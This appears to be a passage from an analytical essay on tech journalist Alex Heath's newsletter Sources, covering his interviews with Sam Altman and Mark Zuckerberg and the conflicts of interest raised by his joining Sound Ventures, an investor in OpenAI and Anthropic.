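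The podcast episode with Altman followed on 1 September. On the newsletter's own site, the full episode is only for paying subscribers, but the free introduction to *Sam Altman on OpenAI's next model and the AI backlash* quotes him as saying that "Getting AI safety right is more important than any company's momentum." Forkast had already quoted this line from the 18 August article, and ThePrint had put a version of it in a headline about the cover story. All three are the same remark, so they should count as one piece of evidence.

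Heath had plenty of access in these weeks, but so did other journalists, and Altman gave them the same message. Two days after the podcast, Axios (2026) quoted him as saying that progress on alignment and safety would determine OpenAI's pace from then on. In Fortune's *Sam Altman on the burden of leading OpenAI amid AI safety concerns* (2026), published on 15 September, he argued again that the company's speed should depend on safety, not business pressure.

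His access did sometimes get him into events closed to most reporters. He attended a preview of Astra for VIP customers, where, as Axios reported, Altman said he expected it to be the first model that "actually invents new things in a way that matters". Altman was stressing caution to the public while promoting a breakthrough to big customers. The two messages are compatible, but it is useful to know both.

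### Zuckerberg in 2025 and 2026

Heath's two interviews with Zuckerberg were a year apart, and both coincided with a product launch. Before the first, in September 2025, Heath visited Meta's headquarters to try its new display glasses. Before the second, in September 2026, he had several days with Muse, an AI agent that works on a user's behalf around the clock. He published the interview on the day Meta released Muse.

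The first interview, in Sources' *I saw Meta's new AI lab*, was mostly about strategy. Zuckerberg said he had set up a new lab because he did not think Meta was on course to reach the frontier. He gave its researchers no deadlines and said they had more computing power per person than those at any other lab. He thought it "quite possible" that AI was a bubble. According to Smith (2025) in *Mark Zuckerberg says Meta 'misspending a couple of hundred billion'*, he also said that misspending a couple of hundred billion dollars would be unfortunate but that the greater risk lay on the other side. Heath also walked through the lab, which he said no other outsider had seen, and found a couple of dozen researchers working near Zuckerberg's desk.

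The second interview was closer to a sales pitch. According to *Mark Zuckerberg on Muse, Meta's biggest AI bet yet*, Meta would give each user up to 100 million tokens (the small chunks of text a model processes) a week for free and later take a small cut of transactions. Heath wrote that he was impressed and called Muse "essentially OpenClaw for normies".

Readers can compare what Zuckerberg said in the two interviews about Llama 4, the model Meta released in 2025. In the first, he cited an agent built on Llama 4 as an early example of AI improving itself, though he said the agent accounted for only a small share of the improvements to Facebook and Instagram. In the second, he explained what had gone wrong with the model.

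Zuckerberg's most specific commitment was about privacy. Muse runs on a virtual computer in Meta's data centres, and he said, "Even Meta cannot see the content that is in there." Heath pointed out that this promise matters a great deal because Meta is asking people to connect their email and messages. But he published his praise on launch day, before outside security researchers could examine the released product.

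Zuckerberg also blamed speculative developers, who secure sites and then sell them, for some of the backlash against data centres. He said Meta's projects met less opposition because the company invests in local jobs and training. Heath included this in his highlights without a reply from a developer or anyone who lives near a data centre. Constellation, an electricity producer, sponsored the post.

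## How Sources was received, and Heath's move into venture capital

Hardly anyone has published an opinion of Sources, so the best guide to what other journalists think of it is whether they use its news. PYMNTS credited Heath with the story about OpenAI's search for an ads chief, Engadget credited him with the story about the adult-mode delay, and Axios has cited him too.

Heath gives a longer list on his About page, but it is harder to check. He writes that dozens of publications have featured his work, including *The New York Times*, CNN and *The Wall Street Journal*, and that his stories have come up in congressional hearings, in lawsuits and on *Saturday Night Live*. He doesn't say which stories or when, and he is describing a career of more than a decade, of which Sources is only the latest part. The Information had already written in a staff biography from about 2021 that the *Times*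 and the *Journal* cited him widely. "Featured" is also loose enough to include outlets with ties to Heath. His list includes *Time*, which he has written for, and *New York* magazine, which had the same owner as The Verge while he worked there.

Heath's most widely repeated work of 2026 was probably the August reporting on OpenAI, which a Chinese site summarised and a Russian one translated. That reporting was for *Time*, so it is better evidence of Heath's standing than of the newsletter's.

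Heath has won several awards from the Society of American Business Editors and Writers, but he does not connect any of them with Sources, and there is no sign that the newsletter itself has won an award. Business Insider once named him one of the most important reporters covering technology, but he had worked there.

The clearest recommendation came from Hunter Walk, who wrote "Worth subscribing!" above an interview with Heath in January 2026. Walk had known Heath for years. As a venture investor, he is the kind of reader Heath wants, but he also has reasons to stay on good terms with a well-connected reporter. The interview that Roush excerpted for the trade press in December 2025 was by Robert Smith of Highwire, a public relations agency, and such agencies pitch their clients to reporters like Heath. Both men may have been sincere, but praise for Sources from people with nothing to gain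 from Heath is harder to find.

Heath says "thousands of decision-makers" read Sources, which is plausible if most of them read for free, since Sidestack recorded only "100+" paying subscribers. He names 19 companies where subscribers work, but the list would be accurate even if each company had only one subscriber. He wrote the list partly for advertisers, whom he invites to get in touch just below it.

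### Joining Sound Ventures

On 10 September 2026 Heath told his readers he was joining Sound Ventures as a partner. He had been franker the day before with Eric Newcomer, who runs the newsletter Newcomer, telling him, "I am hanging up my capital J journalist hat." Heath said he would give up adversarial scoops but keep publishing big interviews and writing about interesting start-ups, including some he would invest in.

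In his notice in Sources, Heath did not mention giving up journalism or scoops, so subscribers who had paid $99 for inside news had to learn from a different newsletter that there would be less of it. He wrote that he would keep writing about what interested him, and that his podcast guests would include founders "in and beyond Sound's portfolio".

Guy Oseary, who manages Madonna and the Red Hot Chili Peppers, founded Sound with the actor Ashton Kutcher in 2015. Kutcher left in the summer of 2026 to start another firm, though he still advises Sound. He left partly because Sound wanted to back more established companies, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report that Giella cites in *Ashton Kutcher's Anthropic Investment Pushes Him Toward Billionaire Status*. Heath had never invested in a start-up before he became a partner at Sound. The only other partners are Oseary and Effie Epstein,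 the managing partner.

A venture capital firm raises money from outside investors and uses it to buy shares in young companies. Its partners look for companies, try to persuade the founders to take their money instead of someone else's, and then help with work such as hiring and finding customers. The firm typically charges its investors about 2% of the fund a year and keeps about 20% of any profit. Sound was raising $300 million for its fifth main fund when Heath joined. If a fund of that size tripled in value, the profit would be $600 million and the firm's 20% would be $120 million. Sound has not published its actual terms, or Heath's.

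Good publicity can help a start-up and the venture firms that back it. A start-up that investors have read about may get more offers when it next sells shares, and so a higher price, which also raises the value of earlier investors' shares. A venture firm can then show that gain to people considering investing in its next fund. The start-up may also find it easier to recruit. Bad publicity for a competitor can have some of the same effects, as can a lack of critical stories about the start-up.

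### What Sound owns

Sound invested in both OpenAI and Anthropic in 2023, before most large venture firms were trying to own both. It later invested much more through special purpose vehicles, which pool investors' money to buy shares in a single company. Newcomer reported the amounts. The figures for Sound's current stakes come from Giella and from John's *Sound Ventures turned $435 million into a $7 billion Anthropic stake* (2026), which both drew on Bloomberg.

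| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| First investment, 2023 | $55 million at a $27 billion valuation | $35 million at a $5 billion valuation |
| Later vehicles | $370 million | About $400 million |
| Reported share of the company | 0.15% | About 0.5% |
| Approximate value, November 2026 | $1.9 billion | $7 billion |

The OpenAI value is 0.15% of $1.25 trillion, Giella's valuation of the company. The percentage came from a leak, so it may be out of date. Bloomberg based its $7 billion figure on the valuation Anthropic was aiming for before it listed on the stock market on 19 November. At that afternoon's share price of about $98, the stake was worth closer to $9 billion. As John pointed out, most of the stake belongs to the people who invested through Sound, not to the firm or its partners.

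Anthropic therefore matters several times as much to Sound as OpenAI does. In September, Sound valued all its holdings at $6.5 billion, less than Bloomberg's figure two months later for the Anthropic shares alone.

Heath named OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face in his notice but gave no amounts. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July, so when Heath covered the aftermath in August, his future employer had money in both companies. Sound Ventures had also invested in Brex, the first sponsor of Sources, according to the 2023 announcement of its AI fund. Nothing suggests that Sound was involved in the sponsorship, and it may have sold its Brex shares by then. But Heath named only three companies, and readers would need Sound's whole portfolio to keep track of his conflicts.

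### The conflict of interest

Newsrooms commonly forbid reporters from owning shares in the companies they cover, because readers can't see what a reporter decided to leave out. Heath now works for a firm that owns such shares, and he plans to write about companies he has picked himself.

The problem with OpenAI and Anthropic is easy to exaggerate. A 1% rise in Anthropic's value adds about $70 million to a $7 billion stake, but no newsletter is likely to cause one, since hundreds of other journalists cover the company. Heath may not share in those gains anyway, because new partners often share only in the profits of funds raised after they arrive. He would still benefit indirectly, because Sound was asking investors for $300 million that same month, and its early investments in the two companies were its best argument.

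For a small start-up, however, an interview in Sources might be the only long piece anyone has published about it, and Heath's subscribers include people at Sequoia, Andreessen Horowitz and Thrive, who could lead its next funding round. If Sound already owned shares in the start-up, a flattering interview could be worth real money to Sound, and few readers would know enough about the start-up to notice what was missing.

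Heath's explanation for joining Sound makes this more of a worry. He wrote that as AI makes software easier to build, founders will depend more on knowing how to tell their story and reach people, and that helping them do so is central to what Oseary and Epstein are building. He did not offer Sources as part of the service, but he owns a newsletter and a podcast that reach the people founders most want to reach. A founder choosing between Sound and another firm would very likely think of that.

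Some of what sources told Heath as a journalist about their employers' plans could also be useful to him as an investor. As late as spring 2026, he was inviting people with sensitive tips to message him and promising that they could start the conversation off the record, according to the text preserved in Newsletterly's *Alex Heath*. There is no evidence that he has used any of this information as an investor, but he did not mention the subject in his notice.

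Heath's main reply is that he will own and run Sources independently of his work at Sound. That would stop Oseary from ordering or killing an article, but it doesn't address Heath's own interests, because he both writes the newsletter and works for the fund. When Newcomer asked about his new position, Heath said, "This world is pretty blurry," and that there was room for good conversations and for "getting founders to open up". This is true, and founders may well open up more to an investor, though they may also be hoping for his money.

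When asked about Sources, Oseary listed his other jobs: "I still manage Madonna. I still manage the Red Hot Chili Peppers." That is a fine answer to whether Heath will have time for both Sources and venture capital, but an odd one to whether he will have conflicts of interest. Everyone knows that a manager is paid to promote the artist, so nobody expects an independent view of Madonna from Oseary.

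The better defence, which neither man quite made, is that Sources can be read as an investor's newsletter. Investors have written blogs and newsletters for years (Walk's recommendation of Sources appeared on one), and readers allow for the author's interests. Heath announced the job publicly, named the three AI companies and told Newcomer that he was no longer a journalist in the full sense. Most of the objection goes away if readers treat Sources this way, but to do that they have to know that an investor is writing it.

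Few people seem to have publicly objected to Heath's move into venture capital. The closest thing to criticism is Newcomer's own description of him as a "not-so-independent tech media persona", in an otherwise friendly article that calls him a top technology journalist. The first two comments under Heath's notice congratulated him, and one commenter looked forward to sharing some deals with him. Little has been written about the move, so the lack of criticism probably reflects a lack of attention more than approval.

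### The August interviews

Heath met Oseary through a mutual friend around the time he launched Sources. Heath wrote that as Oseary described his plans for Sound, he began to wonder about going "all in" instead of just advising the firm. He gave no dates for these conversations.

That summer, his *Time* article on OpenAI's pause came out 23 days before the announcement, the cover story 15 days before and the podcast with Altman nine days before. People rarely agree on a partnership in nine days, so the talks probably overlapped with at least some of this work, but this is a guess based on the dates.

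Sound also had reason to maintain its relationship with Altman. Giella noted that Kutcher had asked Altman for permission before the firm invested in Anthropic, because Anthropic competes directly with OpenAI.

A reporter discussing a job with a firm that has invested in the companies he covers would normally tell his editor, who might give the story to someone else. At Sources, Heath edits his own work. He has not said whether he told *Time*, and his subscribers appear to have first heard of any talks in the notice of 10 September. On 31 August the podcast's website still used Sources' description of him as someone who had covered Silicon Valley "as a journalist for more than a decade".

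Heath's work does not seem to go easy on OpenAI or Anthropic as a favour to Sound. The cover story included OpenAI's embarrassing admission about its unused warning tool. Three months before Anthropic, Sound's most valuable holding, went public, Heath suggested in Sources that it might have undisclosed safety problems. He could settle most of the remaining doubt by saying when the talks about a job began.

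### Since September

Heath has kept publishing, mainly interviews. On 28 October he ran one with Tobi Lütke, the chief executive of the online shopping platform Shopify. According to the AI-generated summary in ClawBeat's *Tobi Lütke on the AI agent revolution and future of Shopify* (2026), Lütke advised AI start-ups on how to charge customers, for example by usage or by taking a commission on sales. He also described a personal AI agent that runs on his own hardware and uses his heart-rate and calendar records to work out what causes him stress. Heath had told Newcomer he would keep doing this kind of interview. It is a weak test of his disclosure practice, because Sound is not known to have backed Shopify.

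An issue about Anthropic, OpenAI or a small company in Sound's portfolio would be a better test. Heath did not promise in September to disclose Sound's stake in a company when he writes about it, or to leave any company to other writers. It is unclear whether he has added disclosures since, because much of his work is paywalled.

On 1 November, more than seven weeks after the announcement, Heath had still not mentioned Sound on the newsletter's public About page. New readers could learn there about his career in journalism and that Anthropic and OpenAI employees subscribe. To learn that his firm owned shares in both companies, they had to find the post of 10 September or see the news elsewhere. Less than three weeks after 1 November, Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq, which allowed readers of Sources to buy them.
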